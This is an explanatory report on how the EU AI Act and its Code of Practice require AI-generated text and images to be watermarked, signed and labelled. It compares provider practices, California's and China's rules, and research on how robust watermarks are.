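Deployers must label deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and could pass for authentic. They must label AI-made or AI-altered text only if someone publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as politics, health, safety or culture. For example, an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council needs a label, but an AI-written fantasy novel doesn't. Even public-interest text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it.

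### Four tests and the limit of feasibility

Article 50(2) requires marking methods to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. A method is effective if people can use it to recognise an AI system's output, and reliable if the detector is accurate on unaltered content. It is robust if the detector stays accurate after ordinary changes and deliberate attacks. It is interoperable if it works across different companies' systems, so that someone can check a text without knowing which chatbot might have written it.

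Providers must pass these tests only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The European Commission treats feasibility as objective, so a small company can't use a lack of staff as an excuse. But no provider has to use a method that isn't yet available, and "state of the art" means accepted good practice rather than the latest research.

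Text watermarks depend heavily on this limit. The Code lists paraphrasing and translation among the ordinary changes that marks should survive, but both usually remove a text watermark. CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which reprints IPTC's commentary, also states, as Puccetti does, that no method yet meets all four tests.

Neither the Code nor the guidelines set a minimum detection rate. Companies that sign the Code have to measure their error rates, but they may use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. It is therefore hard to say how weak a text watermark can be and still comply with the law.

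### What providers can leave unmarked

Providers don't have to mark the results of standard editing, or output that doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied. The guidelines give spelling, grammar and minor stylistic polishing as examples. Providers must mark summaries, as well as rewrites that change the style, structure and meaning.

The guidelines also exempt translations, so when the novelist has Claude translate a Portuguese chapter, the text gets a watermark that the law doesn't require. Stan is right that Claude's watermark covers more than the Act requires, but Article 50 doesn't forbid extra marking. To mark only what the law requires, a provider would have to determine whether each request was for editing, translation or new text.

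The marking duty does not cover source code or comments that form an integral part of it. The Commission exempts code because Article 50(2) exists to help people recognise AI content and code is for computers to run, not because code is hard to watermark. Single words, image captions, a model's intermediate reasoning and messages that only other machines will read are also exempt.

Business documents are exempt too, but only if they are strictly technical, a limited group of professionals will read them, and there is no plan to share them outside the company. A maintenance report for a factory's own engineers could qualify.

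### Which marks the Code requires

The Code describes three kinds of mark. Sub-measure 1.1.1 requires metadata stating whether AI generated or altered the content, with a digital signature and normally a time-stamp. The Code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026) considers it the only technology that fits the description. Sub-measure 1.1.2 requires an imperceptible watermark. Sub-measure 1.1.3 lets providers add fingerprinting or logging, but neither is enough by itself.

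| Output | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Required | Required |
| Text in a PDF, Word or HTML file | Required | Required, unless the text is under 200 tokens |
| Plain text of more than 200 tokens | Not required | Required |
| Plain text of under 200 tokens | Not required | Not required |
| Source code | Outside the duty | Outside the duty |

An image needs two marks because Bontcheva and colleagues found that no single technique could pass all four tests. Plain text needs only one because, in their view, it "cannot transport metadata". C2PA can in fact carry metadata in plain text as invisible characters, but so many applications might remove them that the statement still seems a fair basis for a rule.

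Many chatbot replies are under 200 tokens, so they need no machine-readable mark. According to the Code, 200 tokens is enough for a basic level of reliability, and the limit is expected to fall as methods improve. Published detection rates at that length vary widely, so the limit looks reasonable for some watermarks and too low for others.

The boundary between a file and plain text can be unclear. The Code counts text inside an HTML file as text in a container, but gives text shown on a website as an example of plain text. A chatbot that exports a finished web page should presumably sign it, while one that displays a reply in the browser needs only the watermark.

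Signatories must also try to preserve metadata in files that users give their systems, and their terms must forbid users from deliberately removing metadata marks. That ban doesn't mention watermarks, so it doesn't cover a user who rewords a passage. However, signatories may not offer or promote tools for circumventing marks.

### Models that anyone can download

The AI Act exempts much open-source software, but not from Article 50, so a company that supplies a finished chatbot must mark its output even if the chatbot is free and open-source. A developer that releases only an open-weight model, which other people can download and run, has no marking duty under Article 50(2), because a model isn't yet an AI system. The duty falls on whoever builds a chatbot from the model and supplies it in the EU.

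The Code encourages model developers to provide a watermark that these companies can use. But anyone who downloads a model can run it with software that omits the watermark. The same legal rule applies to image models.

The Code also relaxes its requirements for signed metadata. If a program runs on the user's own computer, the user may be able to extract its signing key. The Code therefore excuses providers from protecting the key when they can't, although a signature that anyone could forge proves little. Providers of open-source systems may also discourage the removal of metadata in their documentation instead of banning it in the licence.

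WITNESS (2026) listed open-weight models among the areas where the second draft of the Code needed strengthening. It also objected that the draft addressed privacy for watermarks and logging but not for signed metadata. The final version partly answers the privacy objection by encouraging providers to keep privacy-sensitive details out of any extra metadata they include.

### The duty to provide a detector

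Article 50(2) requires marks to be checkable. Signatories must offer free detection through a public specification, a program or an online service. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if their costs are substantial.

Two smaller rules would help someone dispute a result. The detector must show whether it found metadata or a watermark, where that is technically feasible. It must also let the user download a signed copy of the result that includes the time and a hash of the content. An accused student could then ask the university to show that it had tested the actual essay. Providers must delete the submitted content immediately after the check.

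The public must be able to check any AI image it may see. For plain text, however, a provider may restrict its watermark detector to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations. Bontcheva and colleagues allow this because text detection is less reliable and could mislead people. The restriction must end once better methods become the state of the art.

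Measure 3.4 deals with the problem of having to ask each provider separately. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt at least one way to connect their detectors:

1. A standard method for sending a query to the right detector and reading its answer.
2. A publicly readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use.
3. A shared detector run by several providers and open to others.
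4. Another solution that works comparably well.

With a signpost, Ana would not have to test the lighthouse history with five detectors, each of which could give a false positive. Signposts suit images better than text, because in text the signpost and the watermark would both need the few places where the model has a choice of words. For text, a shared query service will probably be easier.

### Dates, fines and signatories

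Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but an amendment gave providers of generative systems already on the EU market until 2 December to start marking. This grace period covered only the marking and detection duties, so deployers had to start labelling in August. In *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, Jarovsky (2026) noted on 2 December that the grace period had ended.

The 2 February 2027 date comes from the Code, not the Act. The date binds the Code's signatories, while other providers will have to find another way to show that their detectors are interoperable.

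Nobody has to mark older output retroactively. But if a model generated a public-interest article in July and someone publishes it in September, the article needs a label unless the exception for human review applies.

Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone who believes a company has broken the rules can complain to the national authority.

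The European Commission listed 266 signatories to the Code as of 18 November 2026. Of these, 103 had signed the provider section and 219 the deployer section, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Adobe, Amazon, Apple and xAI aren't on the Commission's list. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) linked Google's decision to its work on C2PA and SynthID.

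A company can sign either section of the Code or both, but the European Commission doesn't let it pick individual commitments. The main advantage of signing is that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to comply, though signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance. A provider that doesn't sign has to justify its own methods, for example by comparing them with the Code, and can expect more questions from the authorities.

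### A press release that a model has polished

Suppose the lighthouse museum is in the EU. A press officer writes a 450-word announcement that its tower will soon reopen, asks a chatbot to polish it and publishes the result on the museum's website. The museum is the deployer, and the press officer, as its employee, is not a separate one.

The provider's duty depends on how much the chatbot changed. Correcting commas and smoothing a few phrases is standard editing and needs no mark. If the chatbot reorganised the announcement and changed its tone and emphasis, the new version needs a watermark, since 450 words is about 600 tokens. If the chatbot delivers it as a Word file, the file also needs signed metadata.

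The museum then has to decide whether to add a visible label. The announcement is public and concerns the safety of a building that people visit, so, unlike an advertisement for gift shop mugs, it probably counts as informing the public on a matter of public interest.

The museum can avoid the label if someone with relevant knowledge reviews the polished version, checking the facts and not just the spelling. For example, the engineers may have approved the stairs for 20 people at a time, and the chatbot may have shortened this to "safe for visitors". The museum must also take editorial responsibility and publish contact details for whoever holds that responsibility.

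The review has to come after the chatbot's last edit, so the press officer's work on the first draft doesn't count. If the director approves the polished text and someone then asks the chatbot to make it livelier, the museum needs a new review or a label. Article 50(4) has no separate exception for light editing, so a review is the safer choice even if the chatbot only corrected the grammar.

Without a review, the museum has to put a label where readers will notice it, such as next to the headline. The EU offers a free icon for this with the words "AI modified".

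| What happened | Does the provider have to mark the text? | Does the museum have to label it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction, then a full review | No | No |
| Substantial rewrite, then a full review | Yes | No |
| Substantial rewrite, then only a spelling check | Yes | Yes |

In the second case, a journalist with access to the provider's detector might find a watermark in an unlabelled announcement. This wouldn't show that the museum had broken the law, because the review removes only the museum's duty, not the provider's. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the second case from the third. The Code requires signatories without existing editorial procedures to have a review policy, but not to document each review.

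### How California and China treat text

California's AI Transparency Act requires a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, but not in text, so it would cover the lighthouse picture but not the history of the lighthouse. It applies to providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users, and its start date, after a delay, was also 2 August 2026. The hidden disclosure must identify the provider, the system and the time of creation. Providers must also offer a free detector and let users add a visible disclosure.

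China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text. Chatbots and AI writing tools must show a notice in the text or next to it in the interface. Files must also carry metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the provider or gives its code. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. A user can ask for a version without the visible notice, but the provider must first explain the user's responsibilities and then keep a record for at least six months.

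China also requires platforms to check uploaded files for the metadata and show a label if they find it, whereas Article 50 leaves both steps voluntary.

| Place | Watermark in the words | Metadata for text | Visible label on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Required by the Code above 200 tokens | Required by the Code in files, with a signature | Required for public-interest text that nobody has reviewed |
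| California | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| China | Encouraged | Required in files | Usually required |

These choices imply different views of what was feasible. China requires marks that any provider can reliably add and that don't depend on watermark detection, although users can delete a notice or copy the words out of the file. California may have omitted text because it seemed too hard to mark, or because the law mainly targets fake pictures and voices.

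The EU took the largest technical risk by requiring text watermarks, even though its Code doesn't treat them as reliable enough to give everyone access to the detection results. An earlier draft was more cautious. According to Mondaq, it let providers rely on fingerprinting or logging where metadata and watermarks were unreliable, and gave text as an example. The final Code no longer accepts either fingerprinting or logging on its own. The experts may have become more confident in watermarks, or more worried about the privacy and cost of storing every answer.

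### Objections to the EU's rule for text

The most serious objection is that the people who read AI text often can't check it. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency", because someone who receives marked content learns nothing from the mark. Article 50(5) requires providers to inform people by the time they first encounter the content. For hidden marks, the European Commission interprets this first encounter as the moment when someone opens the detector to check the content. That interpretation is generous to providers, since readers who suspect nothing will never check.

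The guidelines also require detection to be available to people who may encounter the content. This is hard to reconcile with the Code, which allows text detectors to be restricted to experts. The best argument for the restriction is that an unreliable public detector would lead to false accusations. But Mistral already offers the public a detector, and a yes-or-no tool that required a long passage and used a strict threshold seems better than no access.

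A second objection is that the Commission wants to reduce large-scale fraud, deception and manipulation, but organised fraudsters are the people most likely to remove the mark or use an unmarked model. Marks should still identify a lot of ordinary text from popular chatbots, which is useful to researchers and to schools with sensible policies.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts reject some users' claim that the law makes AI writing worse. Tests on prose support the experts, but the evidence for code is less clear. Article 50(2) does not cover source code, so a provider worried about code quality could switch the watermark off for code without breaking the rule.

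Others fear that a hidden mark will identify the person who used the chatbot. The European Commission answers that marks should show how content was made, not who created it, and that providers shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose. This seems to bar providers from complying with Article 50 by giving each customer a separate watermark key. Authorities can ask signatories for documents and access to their marking systems, so they can find out more easily than the public whether a provider uses such keys.

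## How to choose and combine marks for each kind of output

Suppose the lighthouse museum builds a visitor assistant on another company's model and offers it to the public under the museum's own name. The museum then counts as a provider under the AI Act, so it must ensure that the assistant's output carries the required marks. The assistant produces answers, pictures and leaflets, and each loses its marks in a different way. The table covers these and several other outputs that an organisation might want to mark.

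| Output | Marks available | What usually destroys them | Who can check them | Best choice and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Signed manifest; watermark in the pixels | Uploads, conversions and screenshots remove the manifest; deliberate attacks can remove the watermark | Manifest: anyone. Watermark: anyone, if the provider has a public checker | Both, because the watermark often survives when the manifest doesn't |
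| PDF | Signed manifest; watermark in the words | Editing breaks the manifest, and copied text leaves it behind; rewording removes the watermark | Manifest: anyone. Watermark: usually only approved bodies | Sign the final version, because people forward PDFs whole; the watermark covers copied passages |
| Co-edited Office document | Office provenance marker; watermark in the words; manifest on a finished copy | Editing can remove the manifest; conversion can remove the marker; rewording removes the watermark | Marker: anyone who can open the file's XML. Others: as for a PDF | The marker during editing, then a manifest on the exported copy, because every save changes the file |
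| Web article | Manifest in the page or linked from it; watermark in the words | Changes to the page break the manifest, and copied text leaves it behind; rewording removes the watermark | As for a PDF | A manifest that the publisher renews after each correction, because the publisher controls the page |
| Chat answer | Watermark in the words | Rewording and translation | Usually only approved bodies; anyone, for Mistral's models | The watermark, because it is the only mark that reliably travels with copied text |
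| Short reply | Visible notice in the chat window | Copying the reply | Anyone using the chat | The notice, because the reply has too few words for a watermark |
| Code | Signed manifest; weak watermark | Any change to a signed file | Manifest: anyone | Sign each release, because a signature works at any length |
| Output of an open-weight model | Watermark added by the software that runs the model, or built into the model | Other software leaves out the first; changes to the model weaken the second | Whoever holds the key | A watermark added during generation, because changes to the model don't affect it |

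A file that gets both marks needs the watermark before the signature, since watermarking a signed file would make it stop matching the hash in its signature.

Microsoft lists Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, but not PDFs, as carrying the Office provenance marker. If the museum's staff edit a leaflet that Copilot drafted and then save it as a PDF, both the original manifest and the marker may be lost. Signing the finished PDF with a C2PA tool solves this, provided the new manifest records that AI was involved.

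### Four kinds of application

Puccetti would ideally combine a text watermark with signed metadata in every file that can hold it. For providers that can't do both, the study recommends different methods for four kinds of application.

For general-purpose chatbots, it suggests metadata, watermarks, logging and style detection as separate ways to identify AI text. The EU's Code later required the first two. Adding the other two would find more AI text, but also produce more false positives if one positive result is enough to flag a passage. Puccetti also rates the computing needed for logging as comparable to running the model, whereas a watermark needs less and metadata almost none.

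For assistants that answer questions about one product or service, the study recommends a watermark and style detection because both are inexpensive and the stakes are low. This is the least convincing of the four recommendations, because such answers tend to be too short and factual for either method to work well. A notice in the chat window would be more useful to the museum's visitors, although longer answers still need the watermark.

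Puccetti prefers signed metadata for sensitive documents such as medical reports, and the evidence supports this. If someone changes a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg, the signature check fails, while a watermark would survive the change. The hospital should also keep the signed original, since paragraphs that doctors copy into other systems won't carry the signature.

The fourth recommendation is for open-weight models, and it depends on a different kind of mark.

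### Marks built into open models

An ordinary text watermark depends on the software that picks each token, and anyone who downloads a model can replace that software. A structural mark is instead part of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. For example, a developer can train a model to imitate text with a green-list watermark, so that it tends to choose green tokens whichever software runs it.

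Puccetti recommends structural marks for open-weight models, while acknowledging that they are less effective, robust and reliable than other methods. The main difficulty is that people often change a model after downloading it. They may fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), merge it with another model by blending the two sets of weights, or quantise it (store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer). *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the methods then available and found that they weren't durable against such changes.

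Newer methods do better, but ordinary changes to a model still weaken the mark. *MarkTune* (2025) reports that, in tests of one method, a detector recognised 96% of marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate. This fell to 84% after the researchers pruned the model by removing some of its weights, 75% after they quantised it, and 58% after they merged it with another model. Text quality barely changed, with perplexity rising from 5.04 to at most 5.49. Someone who quantises a model to run it on a laptop would therefore have no reason to notice that the mark had weakened.

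Merging looks like the easier problem. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents a method that withstood every type of merging in its tests, without making the original model worse.

Fine-tuning is more troubling. *OpenStamp* (2026) notes that after instruction fine-tuning, which trains a model on sample requests and answers, a watermark can remain strong in general text but weaken in the model's replies to instructions. Those replies are most of what a chatbot writes. *OpenStamp* also tests its own mark against deliberate removal, with up to 2,500 steps of further training on about 60 million tokens of web text. This is a useful test, but a determined person could train for longer. *MarkTune*'s evaluation covered a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, but not fine-tuning that changes all the weights.

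Puccetti's recommendation therefore makes sense as an extra measure for people who run a model unchanged, but it would be a poor choice as the only mark on a public chatbot. A company that serves an open-weight model controls the software, so it can watermark text during generation as with any other model. Mistral released open-source software for this in the summer of 2026. A structural mark is also weaker evidence of who was responsible, because it can identify the model but not which of the thousands of people who downloaded it produced the text.

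### How five companies mark their output

The largest providers use similar techniques but apply them to different users and products.

| Company | Text watermark | Other marks | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported Claude models, worldwide, with no opt-out | C2PA on supported files | Text from before a model had support; some older models with changed settings |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU; optional in the API | C2PA and SynthID in images; SynthID in audio | ChatGPT text outside the EU; API text unless the customer opts in |
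| Google | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | SynthID across its commercial AI products | Text that someone has translated or reworded |
| Microsoft 365 | Text that a model writes in Copilot or Office | C2PA on new files; Office provenance marker | Manifests lost during editing; no Office marker in PDFs |
| Mistral | Always on in Vibe; optional in the API and Studio | C2PA on supported files | API and Studio text by default; speech transcripts and scanned text |

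How much of the marking the museum has to do itself depends on its supplier. If it builds the assistant on Claude, the text carries a watermark automatically, even when the museum uses Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service. Anthropic adds Content Credentials only where a platform offers Claude's own file-making features. If the museum's software turns Claude's text into a PDF leaflet, the museum has to sign the PDF itself.

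With OpenAI's API, the museum would have to choose a model that supports watermarking and switch watermarking on. With Mistral's, it would have to set an option in every request. A developer who set the option for visitors' questions but forgot the leaflets would produce unmarked leaflets without warning. Mistral leaves the option off because some customers may prefer to add their own marks. That is a fair reason to offer a choice, but marking by default with an opt-out would be safer for small organisations, which are less likely to have someone who knows the rules.

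The companies also differ on where they watermark text. Anthropic marks text worldwide because, it says, it has no durable way to limit the watermark by region. OpenAI started with a regional launch, which it says gives it room to learn from real use. If a magazine's writers in Lisbon and Boston each ask ChatGPT for a draft, the Lisbon draft carries a watermark if that writer is eligible, but the Boston draft doesn't. With Claude, both drafts would carry one. Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't published the criteria for eligible output.

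Worldwide marking is more useful than regional marking to anyone checking a text, because text crosses borders easily, but it also marks the work of people whose own laws don't require it. According to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), OpenAI hasn't said whether it will eventually make its watermark the worldwide default. For now, editors at an EU publisher may get marked text from ChatGPT while the publisher's own API-based tool produces unmarked text.

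Google has used text watermarks at this scale the longest. Nemecek and colleagues describe Google's text watermark as part of Gemini's consumer products, so developers who use Google's models outside those products should check that the output is marked.

Microsoft's three layers may not all survive editing and copying. A file that Copilot has just created can have all three, a heavily edited Word document may have only the marker and a weak watermark, and a paragraph pasted into an email has at most the watermark. The watermark comes from whichever model wrote the text, and Microsoft refers readers to the model provider's detection tools. A reader who doesn't know which company's model Copilot used would have to try several providers' tools.

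### Why OpenAI withheld its watermark in 2024

OpenAI held back its 2024 watermark partly because it was weak against translation and posed a risk to non-native English speakers. TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* reported a broader concern that the mark could harm anyone who used ChatGPT for benign purposes.

Watermarking also carried a commercial risk. In an OpenAI survey of ChatGPT users reported by Willison (2024), 69% expected detection technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. Willison concluded that watermarking would put a company at a disadvantage and still not work, since a determined cheat could switch to another company's model.

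The main change since then is Article 50, which also applies to OpenAI's competitors, so a user in the EU who leaves ChatGPT to avoid a watermark should find one in any other chatbot that complies. Outside the EU, rivals can still offer unmarked text, and ChatGPT's text is unmarked there by default. OpenAI doesn't give competition as its reason for this, but the pattern fits the survey. The risk of losing users also seems real, since Nemecek and colleagues cite press reports that some users cancelled their Claude subscriptions in protest after Anthropic announced its worldwide watermark.

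OpenAI had also become more committed to marking in general. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes how the company added SynthID to images in May and to audio in July, a few months before it turned to text. OpenAI has restricted access to its text detector, which has reduced the risk of false accusations.

The technical objections still apply. The new watermark fails on most heavily edited text, and the determined cheat Willison described can use an open-weight model. OpenAI's reversal is therefore better evidence of a change in the rules than of a breakthrough in watermarking.

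### When two marks disagree

When a file carries two marks, both can pass their checks and still indicate different origins. Suppose someone generates a picture of a lighthouse on fire with a tool that embeds a watermark, then opens it in an editing program and exports it with a valid manifest that records only an edit. A C2PA checker will show a signed, human-edited picture, while a watermark detector will report that it came from an AI model.

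Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, showed how easily a picture's signed manifest can contradict its watermark. They generated 500 pictures with an open image model and hid a 256-bit code in each with Meta's Pixel Seal. Then they signed two copies of every picture. In one copy's manifest, they correctly recorded that a trained model had created the picture. In the other, they recorded that it had been edited in a photo editor, and they omitted the source type.

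Both manifests passed the cryptographic checks. When the researchers uploaded both copies of one picture to the Content Authenticity Initiative's public checker, it showed the first as AI-generated and the second as human-edited. Its only warning was that it didn't recognise the researchers' home-made certificate. A certificate from a trusted authority would have avoided that warning.

The researchers then wrote a program that runs both checks and compares the results:

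| Valid manifest | AI watermark | What the combination suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not found | Nothing about the origin |
| No | Found | Probably AI-generated, with no recorded history |
| Yes | Not found | Only the signer's account is available |
| Yes, and it declares AI | Found | The two marks agree |
| Yes, but it doesn't mention AI | Found | The two marks contradict each other |

The program classified all 3,500 test images correctly. Of these, 2,000 had contradictory marks, including 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing.

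The perfect score is plausible because Pixel Seal is a strong watermark. The detector required 75% of the 256 bits to match. An unmarked picture matches about half of them, and if each bit is like a coin toss, the chance of reaching 75% is less than one in a trillion. Even after the cropping and the simulated screenshots, every marked picture matched at least 90% of its bits.

A newsroom would find the task harder. The researchers used only one watermark and had its detector, whereas a newsroom would need access to a detector for every major image generator. They also didn't test genuine photographs with valid manifests, which a newsroom would least want to flag by mistake. Their misleading manifest listed only an "edited" action, while version 2.3 of the C2PA specification also requires "created" or "opened". A strict checker might therefore reject it, although a forger could add the missing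 action.

Nemecek and colleagues suggest that C2PA could require editing programs to check a picture for a watermark before signing it. This would prevent many honest mistakes, such as when a designer edits a picture without knowing that AI made it, but only if the program can detect the watermark.

Neither mark should automatically win. The watermark is usually better evidence of how the pixels were made, because the manifest may just have left something out. But attackers have managed to transplant some watermarks from one picture to another, so someone could plant an AI watermark on a genuine photograph to discredit it. A person who finds a contradiction could work through it like this:

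1. Read exactly what the manifest states. A manifest that lists an edit and says nothing about AI is incomplete, whereas one that claims a camera took the picture directly conflicts with the watermark.
2. Look through the ingredients and time-stamps for an earlier version, and search any manifest repository for the original record.
3. Ask the signer for the source file, such as the raw data from the camera, and whether they used an AI tool for retouching.
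4. Until there is an answer, report both results, for example "AI watermark found; the signed record doesn't mention AI".

When the marks on a text seem to contradict each other, the explanation is more often innocent. For example, the museum might sign a PDF that names its curator as the author, and a detector might find Claude's watermark in the text. Both marks are correct if Claude translated what the curator wrote. A negative watermark test doesn't normally contradict a manifest that declares AI text, because short or edited AI text often tests negative.

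### One place to check every mark

Ana, who received the lighthouse history by email, would prefer one website that checks for every provider's marks. Puccetti proposes such a service, called a centralised verifier, which a trusted authority would run:

1. The authority agrees shared standards with the providers that choose to take part, including rules for signed records.
2. A user submits a text through a public web page.
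3. The verifier looks for signed metadata. If the signature is valid, it shows the user what the record contains and reports that the text is AI-generated.
4. If there is no valid metadata, the verifier sends the text to every participating provider. Each provider runs its own detector and returns the result.

The third step needs changing. A valid signature doesn't mean AI produced the text, since publishers can sign human writing too. The verifier also stops there without testing for a watermark, so it would miss the contradictions that Nemecek and colleagues created. It would be better to run both checks every time and show both results.

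The providers would have to keep their detectors connected and agree on what counts as a positive result. Some participants in a workshop for Puccetti's study thought a single standard would demand too much of providers. The study therefore also describes a decentralised verifier, in which several trusted organisations run their own services and the central authority only decides which organisations qualify. For example, a fact-checking network might run a service for newsrooms, and a group of universities might run one for schools.

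Each organisation could set its own standards, which would make joining easier. But each service might cover only some providers, so Ana would again have to try several websites. A common query format would mostly solve this problem, because a provider could connect its detector once and let every approved service use it. The Code's signatories have until February 2027 to connect their detectors, and a common format is one of their options.

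Nobody has published the full cost of either design. Puccetti treats the cost of the infrastructure for signing and authenticating metadata as too complex to assess in the study. But the computing costs of watermark tests should be low. At the speed that Sander and colleagues measured for TextSeal, testing a 400-token passage takes about 3 milliseconds. If all 103 providers that had signed the Code by November had detectors that fast, running each of a million passages a day through all of them would take about 80 hours of processing, which four processors could handle. Most of the money would probably go on staff, security and handling disputes.

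False positives would be a bigger problem than the amount of computing. With 103 separate detectors, each with a 1% false-positive rate, a text that a person wrote alone would have a 64% chance of at least one false match. Lowering that chance to 1% would require a rate of about 0.01% for each detector. In the earlier 200-token green-list example, this stricter threshold would reduce the share of marked passages detected from 98% to about 70%. There would be fewer detectors in practice, since many providers build on the same few models, but the verifier would still have to set one error limit for the whole search.

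The other drawback is the loss of privacy, because Puccetti's design would send Ana's email to every participating company. With the two-key scheme from Milis and colleagues, the verifier could instead use each provider's public key to check the email on its own computers, although it would need a longer passage to find the mark.

A shared verifier could also be used to estimate how much of a large collection of text is watermarked. Susser and colleagues argue that watermarks are better suited to this than to judging single items, and compare it to testing wastewater to track a disease through a town. Suppose a detector finds 80% of watermarked papers and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If it flags 9% of the new papers on a preprint site, the share with a watermark is about (9 − 1) / (80 − 1), or 10%. The site could track this share from month to month without accusing any author. The estimate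 would still miss papers from models that don't watermark their output, and a rise could mean only that more providers had switched their watermarks on.
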